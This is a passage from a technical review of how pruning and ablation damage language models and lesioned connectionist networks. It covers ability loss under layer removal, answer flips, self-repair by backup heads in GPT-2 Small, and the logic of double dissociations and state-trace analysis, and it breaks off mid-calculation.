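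Other abilities declined as soon as layers were removed. In Llama 2 70B, these included accuracy on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage. The need to write long answers does not fully explain the early decline, since HellaSwag requires no writing, and accuracy on MMLU held up even when the model had to write out its reasoning first. The order in which abilities fail also depends on the pruning method. When von Rad and colleagues pruned 50% of the weights, HellaSwag was among the best-preserved tests. They classify it as a test of knowledge, whereas Gromov and colleagues classify it as a test of reasoning.

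Later work confirms that mathematical ability is sensitive to layer removal. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that GSM8K scores fell sharply when middle or deep layers were removed from Qwen and Llama models. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that removing very few layers can ruin long chains of reasoning while performance on knowledge tasks stays stable. The damaged models got stuck in loops more often and checked their own work less.

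In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) found that loops are only part of the explanation. They removed one layer at a time from three models. Removing some of the layers that mattered most for mathematics left the text largely fluent. Removing layer 24 of Mistral instead made the model ramble on after giving a valid answer, but did not lower its accuracy. Summarisation, which also requires connected text, was mostly robust.

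Shrestha and colleagues tested arithmetic separately from long answers by asking questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and scoring only the first token of the answer. Removing a quarter of the layers reduced average accuracy across three models from 72.5% to 29%. Retraining the pruned models on the intact models' own responses raised it to 51.1%. The pruned models had lost some ability to calculate, in addition to any trouble with long answers.

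### Changed answers behind stable accuracy

Many individual answers may change even where accuracy is flat. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) counted flips, answers that go from right to wrong or wrong to right. They pruned Llama 2 13B with Wanda and, separately, dropped its last layers. In both cases, flips on MMLU rose steadily with severity while accuracy barely changed.

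It may seem odd that gains and losses should balance, since a wrong answer has only one right option to move to. Here is an invented case with 1,000 questions:

| Intact model | Answers | Changed by pruning | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 36 (6%) | 36 become wrong |
| Wrong | 400 | 72 (18%) | 36 become right, 36 stay wrong |

Accuracy is 60% before and after, but 7.2% of the answers flipped between correct and incorrect. Another 3.6% changed from one wrong option to another, which the count of flips leaves out.

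Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. In Llama 2 70B, this gap averaged 0.76 on MMLU questions that the model answered correctly and 0.43 on those it got wrong. A small disturbance is therefore more likely to change a wrong answer than a correct one. The second choice is also right more often than a random choice.

When Dutta and colleagues compressed models by storing their weights less precisely, answers flipped more often on harder tests, with 12–30% flipping on GSM8K and 2–4% on TriviaQA. Flips also correlated closely with KL divergence on MMLU, with a rank correlation of 0.98. However, *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) compared 802 altered models and found that the same divergence changed fewer next-word choices on GSM8K than on ordinary text, because most of the divergence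 on GSM8K comes from a few words.

### Are the weights behind the first failure more fragile?

If mathematics fails before factual knowledge, the weights it depends on may be more fragile, but the tests or the pruning method could also produce that order.

Chance levels are one source of distortion. A model that has lost all its knowledge still gets 25% on a test with four options and almost nothing on GSM8K. If $a_0$ is the intact accuracy, $a_s$ the accuracy after pruning and $c$ the chance level, the share of real ability that remains is $(a_s - c)/(a_0 - c)$. Applied to von Rad and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B, pruned to 50% with SparseGPT, this gives:

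| Test | Intact | Pruned | Share of accuracy kept | Share above chance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79.1% | 71.7% | 91% | 86% |
| MMLU | 61.4% | 48.3% | 79% | 64% |
| GPQA-Diamond (hard science) | 33.3% | 22.2% | 67% | none |
| GSM8K | 76.8% | 36.9% | 48% | 48% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 30.2% | 8.4% | 28% | 28% |

The gap between MMLU and GSM8K shrinks from 31 points to 16, and GPQA-Diamond moves from the middle of the order to the bottom. Von Rad and colleagues attribute GPQA-Diamond's apparent robustness to its multiple-choice format, but the pruned model did no better than guessing.

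The same problem affects Jin and colleagues' 5% rule. On a task with two options, a model with 80% accuracy can lose 4 points under the rule, which is 13% of its 30-point lead over chance. A model with 60% accuracy can lose 3 points, which is 30% of its lead. To check that linear classification was not too easy, Jin and colleagues made it harder by doubling the length of the inputs, and the tolerated sparsity rose from 60% to 80%. It may have risen because the rule is looser near chance. Chance cannot explain the result for made-up answers, though, because the model had to write those out.

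The answer format also affects which abilities fail first. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) removed eight attention or feed-forward blocks from Mistral. Multiple-choice and retrieval performance stayed close to normal, but performance collapsed on tasks that require writing. A model that is writing must pick each token from its whole vocabulary, so pruning can change the result in many more ways than when the model ranks a few fixed options. In Zhang and colleagues' study, scores on FOLIO and Temporal Sequences eventually fell below chance. The model had probably stopped producing usable answers, so those scores no longer measured logical reasoning.

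Problems that take more steps can fail earlier even if pruning harms every step equally. If a GSM8K problem takes five steps, each with an independent chance $p$ of success, accuracy is $p^5$. Qwen3-8B's fall from 87.6% to 28.1% would then correspond to a fall in $p$ from 97% to 78%. The model would have kept 80% of its success per step but only 56% of its accuracy on factual questions, so by this measure fact recall was damaged more. Real steps are not independent or equally hard, but the example shows that which ability seems to fail first can depend on whether success is measured per problem or per step.

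The most direct evidence against the fragile-weights explanation comes from changing the calibration data while keeping the model and the severity fixed. Wanda and SparseGPT usually take their calibration text from C4, a collection of web pages. If little of that text involves mathematics, weights that matter mainly for mathematics get low scores. Von Rad and colleagues replaced it with mathematics and science questions, and the pruned Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 36.9% to 55%. Some of these questions came from the same collection as the test, which may explain part of the gain.

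Other studies point the same way:

- *Think Before You Prune* (2025) found that calibrating on mathematical reasoning improved accuracy on hard mathematics by 7.1–8.4%, but the benefit did not carry over to other subjects.
- *AIMER* (2026) reports that, when pruning removes whole experts, calibrating on code often preserves coding, while web text often helps with multiple-choice questions.
- *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025) crossed nine calibration sets with 24 tasks. Accuracy on some tasks, such as judging the sentiment of reviews, varied considerably with the calibration set, whereas accuracy on a science quiz hardly changed.
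- *OBC-Prune* (2026) delayed the collapse of reasoning by about ten percentage points of sparsity through a different choice of calibration data.

The scoring rule used for pruning can also change the order in which abilities fail. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) pruned Llama 3 to 50% in two ways. Wanda preserved more accuracy on GSM8K, while a rule based on the measured effects of attention heads preserved more on a multiple-choice science test.

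Calibration cannot explain every early loss of reasoning. Shrestha and colleagues also removed layers from the end of the network, which requires no calibration data, and tasks that require writing still generally recovered less than multiple-choice tests. Their arithmetic test, which avoids the problems of long answers and multiple steps of writing, supports the view that calculation depends on particular layers more than multiple-choice performance does. It does not show that the individual weights in those layers are more fragile, because removing a layer removes all its weights at once.

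## How other components respond as damage grows

Llama 2 models can lose about half of their layers before their exam scores drop sharply. A small lesion may have no visible effect even when a larger one has a severe effect, partly because undamaged components can limit the damage through redundancy or self-repair. Redundancy means that two or more components each supply enough for a task, so the model can lose one without failing. Self-repair means that the outputs of other components change after an ablation and offset part of the loss. In both cases the remaining weights stay the same, but later components apply them to a residual stream that the ablation has altered.

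In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) removed feed-forward blocks from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers. When they removed one block at a time, the model still did well on their task unless the missing block was the first. When they removed all the blocks after the first, it could no longer do the task.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

The model had to identify an indirect object. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues measured the difference between the two names' logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. In the intact model the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

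GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". "Interpretability in the Wild" traces this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Three of them, the name movers, attend to "Mary" and raise its score. Two negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to. Several backup name movers contribute little in the intact model, but copy the right name to the output when the researchers ablate the regular name movers.

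McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained in *Copy Suppression* that when earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text, a negative head lowers that word's score. Without the name movers, the prediction of "Mary" is weaker, so the negative heads suppress it less. This reduced suppression accounted for 39% of the self-repair in the task. McDougall and colleagues concluded that the backup heads work by a different mechanism.

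### The Hydra effect and partial repair

Self-repair also occurs in larger models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers in a model with seven billion parameters while it completed factual statements. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the right answer. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the score of the model's preferred word, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model had been trained without dropout, so self-repair does not depend on training with missing parts.

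Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount it adds to the correct word's score through its own output, leaving aside its influence on later components. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct word's score and ablating it lowers that score by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5) = 0.3$. Many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from one word to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes self-repair exceeded the loss, and the correct word scored higher without the head than with it.

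Some of the repair needs no response from any other head or neuron. Removing a head often makes the residual stream smaller, and the normalisation just before the final scores then amplifies everything that remains. If $R$ is the stream's size before ablation divided by its size afterwards, and nothing else changes, then

$$\Delta\text{score} = (R-1)\,\text{score} + R\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

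Suppose the correct word's score is 15, the head directly adds 0.5 of that, and $R$ is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the score by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so a 2% change in size offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but describe the figure as a rough guide.

The replacement value affects this part of the repair. Ablating one head in a small Pythia model, on the words where it had the largest direct effect, shrank the residual stream 91% of the time with resampled values, 99% with means and 100% with zeros.

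### Scaling the name movers down in steps

Removing a head completely shows only the end point of the response. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, returned to the name movers in GPT-2 Small and reduced their output to zero in four equal steps. At each step they measured the size of the other heads' outputs relative to the intact model, and how much further the margin fell when they also ablated a backup head:

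| Name-mover output removed | Size of backup output | Size of random heads' output | Further loss from ablating a backup | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.047 | 2.58 |
| 25% | 1.038 | 1.002 | 0.062 | 2.50 |
| 50% | 1.077 | 1.003 | 0.076 | 2.44 |
| 75% | 1.114 | 1.005 | 0.090 | 2.40 |
| 100% | 1.150 | 1.006 | 0.104 | 2.36 |

The output of the backup heads rose by almost the same amount at every step, while that of the random heads barely changed. There was no sign of a damage threshold at which the backups switched on. A backup head's measured importance also more than doubled once the name movers had been removed, so it depended on how severe the damage was elsewhere.

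In the main experiment, completely removing the name movers eliminated a direct contribution of 2.52 but lowered the margin by only 0.28. The eight backups' combined contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The contribution of the other 133 heads, which include the negative name movers, rose by about as much, from −0.77 to +0.39, so the backups provided only about half of the compensation from heads.

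Gong and colleagues then removed the name movers while holding the backups' outputs at their values in the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response had prevented about two thirds of the total loss. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of removing each separately. A researcher who ablated only one group at a time would therefore underestimate the importance of both.

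Conditional co-ablation uses this dependence to find backups. It ranks each head by how much the effect of ablating it grows once the main heads have been ablated. It ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best of the standard attribution methods applied to the intact model. However, another ranking based on the intact model did almost as well, at 93%, by measuring how closely the size of each head's output varied with that of the name movers.

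The response also depended on which heads were removed, even when the disturbance to the output was similar. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and disturbance of the output. When they removed one of the 16 closest sets instead of the name movers, the known backups outranked other heads only about 40% of the time.

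### A fixed slope instead of a switch

Ahmad and colleagues argue that nothing switches on when a component fails. In their account, a later unit, such as a neuron, already responds to the component in the intact model, and ablation only moves it along a line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + g\lambda$$

Here $E$ is the unit's contribution to the margin for the correct verdict, and $\lambda$ is the dose defined earlier, with +1 for the intact signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for full inversion. The term "own" is what the unit contributes when the signal is absent. The slope $g$ is the same at every dose. We call a unit a counterweight if its slope is negative, meaning it pushes against the signal, and a relay if its slope is positive, meaning it passes the signal on.

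To measure $E$ at each dose, Ahmad and colleagues replaced the unit's activation with its value on the opposite prompt and recorded how far the margin fell. They did this for units whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood. Of 81 such units downstream of the ablated neurons, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. These were 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Seven of the other 13 had slopes close to zero, and six narrowly missed the statistical cut-off.

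They fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the response is smooth, but not that it is exactly straight, since curves through the same three points predicted the new values better. The law also holds only as far as full inversion, because of the levelling off described earlier.

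Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the three units they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda estimated. The results are compatible because Ahmad and colleagues replaced one activation with another instead of deleting it, so the residual stream did not have to shrink.

The main evidence comes only from true-or-false questions and a single answer position. Ahmad and colleagues also tested ten later heads in GPT-2 Small's name circuit. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights, including several of the documented backups. The strongest was the negative head that McDougall and colleagues had studied, whose slope of −0.89 was seven times the next largest.

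### What ablation records at half and full removal

Suppose a component supplies 10 units of evidence for the right word, and a counterweight subtracts 3 when the component is intact, so together they contribute 7. If the counterweight follows the linear law with own = 0 and $g = -3$, it subtracts 1.5 when half of the component's output is gone and nothing when all of it is gone.

The table compares this counterweight with two invented backups. One grows steadily from 0 to 3 as the component fails. The other stays at 0 until three quarters of the component's output has gone, then jumps to 3. Each loss is the fall in the total from its intact value:

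| Component's output removed | Component | Counterweight | Loss | Gradual backup | Loss | Sudden backup | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 5 | −1.5 | 3.5 | +1.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 5 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 7 | +3 | 7 | +3 | 7 |

When another component compensates for part of the damage, removing half of a component lowers its direct contribution by 5, but ablation measures a loss of only 3.5. At full removal, the measured loss is 7 and the direct contribution falls by 10. Ablation therefore understates the direct contribution by 30% in both cases, though it correctly measures how much the model as a whole loses.

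With the sudden backup, ablation gives the right direct contribution at half removal but understates it at full removal. All three arrangements lose 7 at full removal, so testing only full removal can't distinguish them. Testing half removal as well distinguishes the sudden backup from the other two, but it doesn't distinguish the counterweight from the gradual backup. Ablating each of those in the intact model does, because ablating the counterweight raises the total by 3, while ablating the backup changes nothing.

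Rushing and Nanda argue that this kind of error seldom changes which components look important, because importance varies so widely between components. It could still change whether a borderline component looks important, especially if ablating some components triggers more repair than ablating others.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

The gradual backup also follows the linear law. Its slope is −3, the same as the counterweight's, but its own contribution is 3 instead of 0. Gong and colleagues describe "dormant" backups that "wake up", and Ahmad and colleagues describe a release of opposition that was already there. Both descriptions fit a line with a negative slope, but they differ over where it starts. A unit that contributes nothing in the intact model can still have a nonzero slope, and Gong and colleagues' nearly equal steps look much more like such a line than like a switch.

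The accounts differ on individual heads. Gong and colleagues found that the direct contribution of one backup head, head 6 in layer 10, tripled from 0.07 to 0.21 after they removed the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues measured a slope of −0.012 for the same head, too small to distinguish from zero.

The difference could come from what each study substituted for the name movers' output. Gong and colleagues used zeros, which leave neither name in that output. At a dose of 0, Ahmad and colleagues' method uses the average of an output that promotes "Mary" and one that promotes "John", which removes the preference between the names but keeps both. A backup that responds when no name has been copied would therefore respond to the zeros but not to the average.

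Rushing and Nanda suggest a mechanism of this kind, in which a signal that the task is unfinished stays in the residual stream until some head completes it. Nobody has tested whether this explains the disagreement, and the two studies also measured contributions differently. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out units that become active only after ablation.

Both studies also average over prompts, and a smooth average can hide abrupt changes, as it can with layers. A head could switch on at a different severity for each prompt. Rushing and Nanda found that repair varies from word to word, which is consistent with this possibility. Dose curves for single prompts would help to test it.

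### Smooth changes inside, abrupt changes in the text

Even if every component responds smoothly, the chosen word can change abruptly, because greedy decoding picks whichever word has the highest score. Take the component and counterweight from the example, and suppose the rest of the network favours a wrong word by 4. If $s$ is the fraction of the component's output removed, the right word's margin is

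$$7(1-s) - 4 = 3 - 7s$$

The margin reaches zero when about 43% of the output has been removed. If these are the only two candidates, the right word's probability falls only from 55% at $s = 0.40$ to 48% at $s = 0.44$, but greedy decoding switches from the right word to the wrong one at the threshold. All larger lesions give the same error.

Self-repair moves this threshold. If the counterweight always subtracted 3, the margin would be $3 - 10s$, and the word would change once 30% of the component's output was removed. The threshold also depends on the margin before ablation, so a larger model could fail at a different severity even if its components responded in the same way.

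Ahmad and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma 2. On true statements, one counterweight neuron lowered the margin for the correct verdict by 1.42 in the intact model. It raised the margin by 0.47 when they fully inverted the main signal, and by 1.07 at a dose of −3. Between full inversion and −3, the average margin fell from +1.55 to −0.83, so the favoured verdict changed from true to false even though the neuron's contribution to the correct verdict's margin had grown.

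In longer text, a small shift in the scores can change one word, which becomes part of the input for every word that follows and can send the response onto another subject or into a loop. A sudden change in the kind of failure is therefore weak evidence that a component has switched on or off at that severity, and unchanged text is equally weak evidence that nothing has happened inside the network. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, contributions worth more than two points moved between heads, yet the average margin still favoured the right name by 2.29.

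## When a selective deficit shows a specialised part

Researchers often damage a component and infer its function from the task that suffers most. A lesion that impairs one task more than another is a dissociation, and it may mean that the component is specialised for the first task. But the first task may instead be harder, or the lesion may have reached a severity at which one task fails and the other does not. Neuropsychologists have argued over this inference for decades, and some of the best evidence comes from small networks that researchers lesioned in the 1990s.

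### The argument and its premises

The usual argument has three premises:

- Damage to component A impairs task X more than task Y.
- Scores on X and Y are comparable, so the larger loss means a greater dependence on A.
- The rest of the network works as it did before the damage.

If all three hold, A serves X. Each of them can depend on severity.

The first premise may be true at one severity and false at another. If accuracy on both tasks starts near 100% and ends near zero, any gap between them has to open and then close, so a researcher who tests only mild or only extreme lesions may miss it.

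The second premise fails if X is more demanding. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of a damaged knee that still allows normal walking but not normal running. Running demands more of the knee, but the knee is not specialised for running.

The third premise belongs to an older view of the mind. In this view, as *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks* describes it, the mind is a set of discrete components, each with its own function, and brain damage can affect them one at a time. But in GPT-2 Small, the backup heads contributed more with every step of damage to the name movers, so the rest of the network also changes by an amount that depends on the severity of the damage.

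A second lesion can rule out the simplest alternative, that X is just the harder task, if damage to another component, B, impairs Y more than X. This pair of results is a double dissociation, which Malharin and colleagues describe as the usual gold standard for initial evidence of separate functions.

### One shared resource at two severities

Which task is harder can itself change with severity. Suppose X and Y draw on one shared resource, and nothing in the network is specialised for either. Accuracy on X drops as soon as the resource shrinks but then levels off. Accuracy on Y holds up at first and then collapses:

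| Resource left | Accuracy on X | Accuracy on Y | Task that suffers more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Neither |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.90 | X |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.20 | Y |

If damage to A leaves 0.6 of the resource and damage to B leaves 0.2, A seems to serve X and B seems to serve Y. Removing the same fraction of A and B would not prevent this mistake, because equal fractions can disturb the network very differently.

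Zhang and colleagues' pruning results contain a similar reversal. At 60% sparsity, their Llama model had lost more accuracy on the logic problems in FOLIO than on Temporal Sequences, but at 70% it had lost far less. Had these been lesions to two different components, they would have looked like a double dissociation between two kinds of reasoning. (By 70% the model may also have stopped giving usable answers.)

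In 1988, the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice set out a stricter test, which requires one lesion to leave better performance on one task and the other lesion to leave better performance on the other task. The shared-resource example and the pruning results both fail this test. In the shared-resource example, the milder lesion leaves better performance on both X (0.70 against 0.55) and Y (0.90 against 0.20).

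No single resource can pass the test if having more of it never harms either task. Let two lesions leave amounts $r_1$ and $r_2$, and let $f_X$ and $f_Y$ be the accuracy on each task with a given amount. Then

$$f_X(r_1) > f_X(r_2) \;\Rightarrow\; r_1 > r_2 \;\Rightarrow\; f_Y(r_1) \ge f_Y(r_2)$$

The lesion that leaves better performance on X therefore leaves performance on Y at least as good.

The proof depends on scores never improving as damage increases, but some measures of failure do improve. In Roll and colleagues' experiment, Gemma produced much less text with all the gate weights removed than with 75% removed, and so produced fewer loops and digressions. If a researcher treated "producing text" and "avoiding loops and digressions" as two tasks, the model would do better on the first after the 75% lesion and better on the second after the full lesion. The two lesions would then pass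 Shallice's test even though they target the same matrices.

### State-trace plots

A state-trace plot can show a whole series of lesions instead of only two. Each lesion is one point, with accuracy on task X along one axis and accuracy on task Y along the other. Severity is on neither axis, so researchers do not have to decide which severities are equivalent across components. *State-trace analysis* explains that a single curve is usually taken to mean that one process could account for performance on both tasks, while more than one curve is taken as evidence of more than one process.

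The three rows of the shared-resource table lie on a single rising curve. A lesion that left scores of 0.40 on X and 0.80 on Y would not lie on that curve, because its X score is lower than that of the most severe lesion in the table but its Y score is far higher.

The psychologists John Dunn and Kim Kirsner analysed the logic of dissociations in 1988. Nobody knows how scores relate to the underlying process. The relation may be curved and may differ between tasks, so one score could drop more than another even if both tasks depend on the same process.

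Even passing Shallice's test is not conclusive, because damage that harms one task may help the other. For instance, pruning made one of Jin and colleagues' models better at using made-up answers from a passage, perhaps because it had removed the true ones from the model's memory. A heavier lesion to fact memory could then lower accuracy on trivia and raise it on made-up answers, even though only one resource is involved. On a state-trace plot, lesions of different severity would form a single falling curve.

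Dunn and Kirsner therefore looked for a pattern that neither a rising nor a falling curve can produce. In a reversed association, which requires at least three lesions, accuracy on the two tasks changes in the same direction between one pair of lesions and in opposite directions between another pair. Kadlec and van Rooij call it a stronger version of the double dissociation and say it is enough to infer at least two processes.

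However, two processes need not correspond to two parts of the network. As a random mask damages more of one matrix, the matrix's output shrinks steadily, but the distortion of that output peaks at 50% severity. Suppose the shrinkage lowers accuracy on task X, and only the distortion lowers accuracy on task Y. Accuracy on both tasks falls as severity rises from 0% to 50%. After that, accuracy on X keeps falling while accuracy on Y recovers. Damage to a single matrix can therefore produce a reversed association.

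### Visual and semantic errors from the same lesion

Researchers can check these inferences in small networks whose structure they know. In 1991, Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice lesioned a network that had learned to read words. They wanted to explain deep dyslexia, a disorder in which people with brain damage make semantic errors, such as reading "river" as "ocean", and visual errors, such as reading "scandal" as "sandals". Nearly all these patients make both kinds of error, which is puzzling if separate parts of the brain handle letters and meanings.

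The network in *Deep dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) had 28 letter units, which fed 40 intermediate units, which fed 68 units for features of meaning such as "has legs". Sixty clean-up units received signals from the feature units and sent signals back to them. Over several cycles, this loop turned a roughly correct pattern into the exact meaning of a known word. A stable pattern that the network settles into this way is called an attractor.

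The network learned 40 short words in five categories, such as animals and foods. Hinton and Shallice then removed units or connections at random, or added noise to the weights, over a range of severities. They made ten random versions of each lesion. They took the word whose meaning was closest to the network's output as its answer, but recorded "no response" if the match was poor or another word was nearly as close. For the word "cat", they classed "cot" as a visual error, "dog" as semantic, "rat" as mixed and "mug" as unrelated.

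Lesions at nearly every site produced visual, semantic and mixed errors more often than chance. The exception was the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, where the network was most resistant to damage. Lesions near the letters caused relatively more visual errors, and lesions near the meanings caused more semantic ones. But even damage confined to the clean-up loop, which deals only with meanings, caused visual errors more often than chance. This is probably because similarly spelled words start the network in similar states, so a distorted attractor can draw it to the wrong word. A visual error is therefore poor evidence that the damaged part processes letters.

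Mixed errors give a further test of whether the two kinds of similarity act separately. Some visual errors will be related in meaning by chance, and some semantic errors will look alike by chance. If $V$ and $S$ are the numbers of purely visual and purely semantic errors, and $v$ and $s$ are the chances that two random words are visually or semantically similar (here $s$ is not severity), the expected number of mixed errors is

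$$M = V\,\frac{s}{1-s} + S\,\frac{v}{1-v}$$

In this set of words $v$ was 0.36 and $s$ was 0.18, so the formula predicts about 78 mixed errors for every 100 purely visual and 100 purely semantic ones. All but one type of lesion produced more mixed errors than predicted. Plaut and Shallice later found this excess in only some network designs, although almost all the designs produced all three kinds of error together.

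A single accuracy score can be misleading, because lesions with similar accuracy can leave very different amounts of information about meaning. Removing all the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units left 40% of answers correct, and removing 30% of the connections from the letter units to the intermediate units left 35% correct. When the network gave no response, its output was still closest to the right category 92% of the time after the first lesion, but only 48% of the time after the second (chance was 20%).

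In the other result, damage to the connections from the clean-up units back to the meaning units left the network reading 75% of food words correctly but at most 34% in any other category. The same lesion had no such effect in a second network, which differed only in the random weights at the start of training, so this dissociation does not establish that the connections serve everything except food. Researchers can rarely make this check on language models, because developers usually release only one training run.

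### Concrete and abstract words

People with deep dyslexia usually read concrete words such as "rope" better than abstract words such as "role". The opposite pattern is very rare, but one well-known patient showed it. The two patterns together form a double dissociation, which could suggest that the brain has separate parts for concrete and abstract words.

Plaut and Shallice built a network without such parts. It learned 20 concrete and 20 abstract words, and the only systematic difference was that abstract words had far fewer features of meaning. The network had a direct pathway from letters to meanings and a clean-up loop, as before, and a further stage turned meanings into sounds. Plaut and Shallice made 50 random lesions at each site and severity. The table gives the percentage of words read correctly after damage to the first connections in the direct pathway and after damage to the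 connections from the clean-up units to the meaning units:

| Connections removed | Direct: concrete | Direct: abstract | Clean-up: concrete | Clean-up: abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88.6 | 69.0 | 88.7 | 83.1 |
| 15% | 67.1 | 40.0 | 67.2 | 65.0 |
| 30% | 38.3 | 16.1 | 42.3 | 42.3 |
| 50% | 16.7 | 4.4 | 18.8 | 27.2 |
| 70% | 7.4 | 1.5 | 12.2 | 21.6 |

Damage to the direct pathway reduced accuracy on abstract words more than on concrete words at every severity. The gap grew from 20 points to 27 at a severity of 20%, then shrank to 6 as accuracy on both kinds of word approached zero. With clean-up damage, concrete words had a small advantage at low severity, but abstract words were ahead by 8 to 9 points at the two highest severities. Only the advantage for abstract words was statistically significant.

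These results pass Shallice's test only when the two kinds of damage are compared at different severities, which the test allows. Removing 30% of the direct connections leaves better reading of concrete words than removing 50% of the clean-up connections (38.3% against 18.8%), but worse reading of abstract words (16.1% against 27.2%). At equal severities, the network with clean-up damage does at least as well on both kinds of word in every row.

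A state-trace plot of the table shows two curves. At 15%, the two lesions leave the same accuracy on concrete words, about 67%, but accuracy on abstract words is 40% after one lesion and 65% after the other. The pair that passed Shallice's test also shows a reversed association when the 5% lesion to the direct pathway is added. The data therefore meet the strictest criterion, and more than one process affects performance.

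Neither the direct pathway nor the clean-up pathway is specialised for concrete or abstract words, since both kinds of word use both pathways. Plaut and Shallice attribute the selective deficits to how much each kind of word depends on each pathway. A concrete word has many features, which strongly activate the clean-up units, so the clean-up loop can repair a weak signal from the direct pathway. An abstract word has too few features to get much help from the loop, so it relies mainly on the direct pathway. After severe clean-up damage, the network can still read many abstract words through the direct pathway alone, but most concrete words have lost the support they depended on.

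Measurements in the intact network partly support this explanation. The clean-up units took values near 0 or 1 for concrete words but stayed closer to 0.5 for abstract ones, as expected if abstract words barely engage them. Plaut and Shallice also expected the direct pathway to organise abstract words by meaning more strongly than concrete words before clean-up began, but they found the opposite.

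### Individual lesions of the same severity

The figures in the table are averages over 50 lesions, but a neuropsychologist often studies one patient, and a researcher may lesion a language model with only one mask. In "Double dissociation without modularity" (1995), David Plaut examined individual lesions to the same kind of network. As Malharin and colleagues report, damage to the direct pathway led mainly to deficits for abstract words, and damage to the clean-up pathway mainly to deficits for concrete words. But some random lesions to each pathway produced the opposite deficit, so a researcher who happened to pick the right two lesions could find a double dissociation within one pathway.

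Malharin and colleagues repeated the test in a simpler network that had only letter units and meaning units, with connections from letters to meanings and among the meaning units. They trained ten networks on 80 words, made ten copies of each and removed 10% to 80% of the connections in steps of ten percentage points. They measured how far the damaged network's output was from the correct meaning. When they damaged the connections from letters to meanings, most copies did worse on abstract words, but at every severity some did worse on concrete words. When they damaged the connections among the meaning units, the copies almost always did worse on concrete words.

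These results are weaker evidence than they may seem. Malharin and colleagues counted a copy as selectively impaired if its error was larger for one kind of word, however small the difference. The distance measure may also exaggerate the deficits for concrete words. If damage set every output to zero, the distance from the correct meaning would be the square root of the word's number of features. A word with 16 features would then have an error of 4, and a word with 4 features an error of 2, even though the network had lost both words entirely.

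Random variation alone can produce large differences in both directions. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single route and a single mechanism, in which apparent double dissociations came from the two tails of a bell curve. If the difference between two tasks averages zero across masks and has a standard deviation of 10 points, about two lesions in every hundred will leave X more than 20 points ahead of Y, and another two will do the reverse. Reporting one lesion from each tail would give what looks like a convincing double dissociation.

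A statistical test can guard against this if it uses the right comparison. *Wanted* (2003) proposes criteria for dissociations in single patients and warns against treating a small control group's average and spread as exact. With ten control lesions, for example, a cut-off of 1.96 standard deviations would flag about 9% of ordinary lesions instead of the intended 5%.

### Categories that fail at different severities

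Some people with brain damage have more trouble with natural kinds, such as animals and fruit, and others with artifacts, such as tools. Devlin, Gonnerman and colleagues modelled both patterns in *Category-specific semantic deficits in focal and widespread brain damage* (1998). Their network grouped features by type, such as perceptual or functional, but had no separate region for any category. Both localised and widespread damage to the network produced category-specific deficits.

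The deficits also changed as damage progressed. In an earlier account of the same kind of model, Gonnerman, Andersen and colleagues (1997) argued that the selective deficits in Alzheimer's disease reflect different points in its progression. Perry (1999) writes in *Testing a computational account of category-specific deficits* that patients with mild symptoms sometimes have more trouble naming artifacts, while those with more severe symptoms almost always have more trouble with natural kinds.

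Devlin and colleagues attribute these effects mainly to correlated features, meaning features that tend to occur together, such as having eyes and being able to see. A toy calculation shows how correlation could reverse a deficit. Suppose the network recognises an artifact by one distinguishing feature, which survives damage of severity $s$ with probability $1-s$. It recognises a natural kind by five correlated features, which can restore one another as long as at least three survive:

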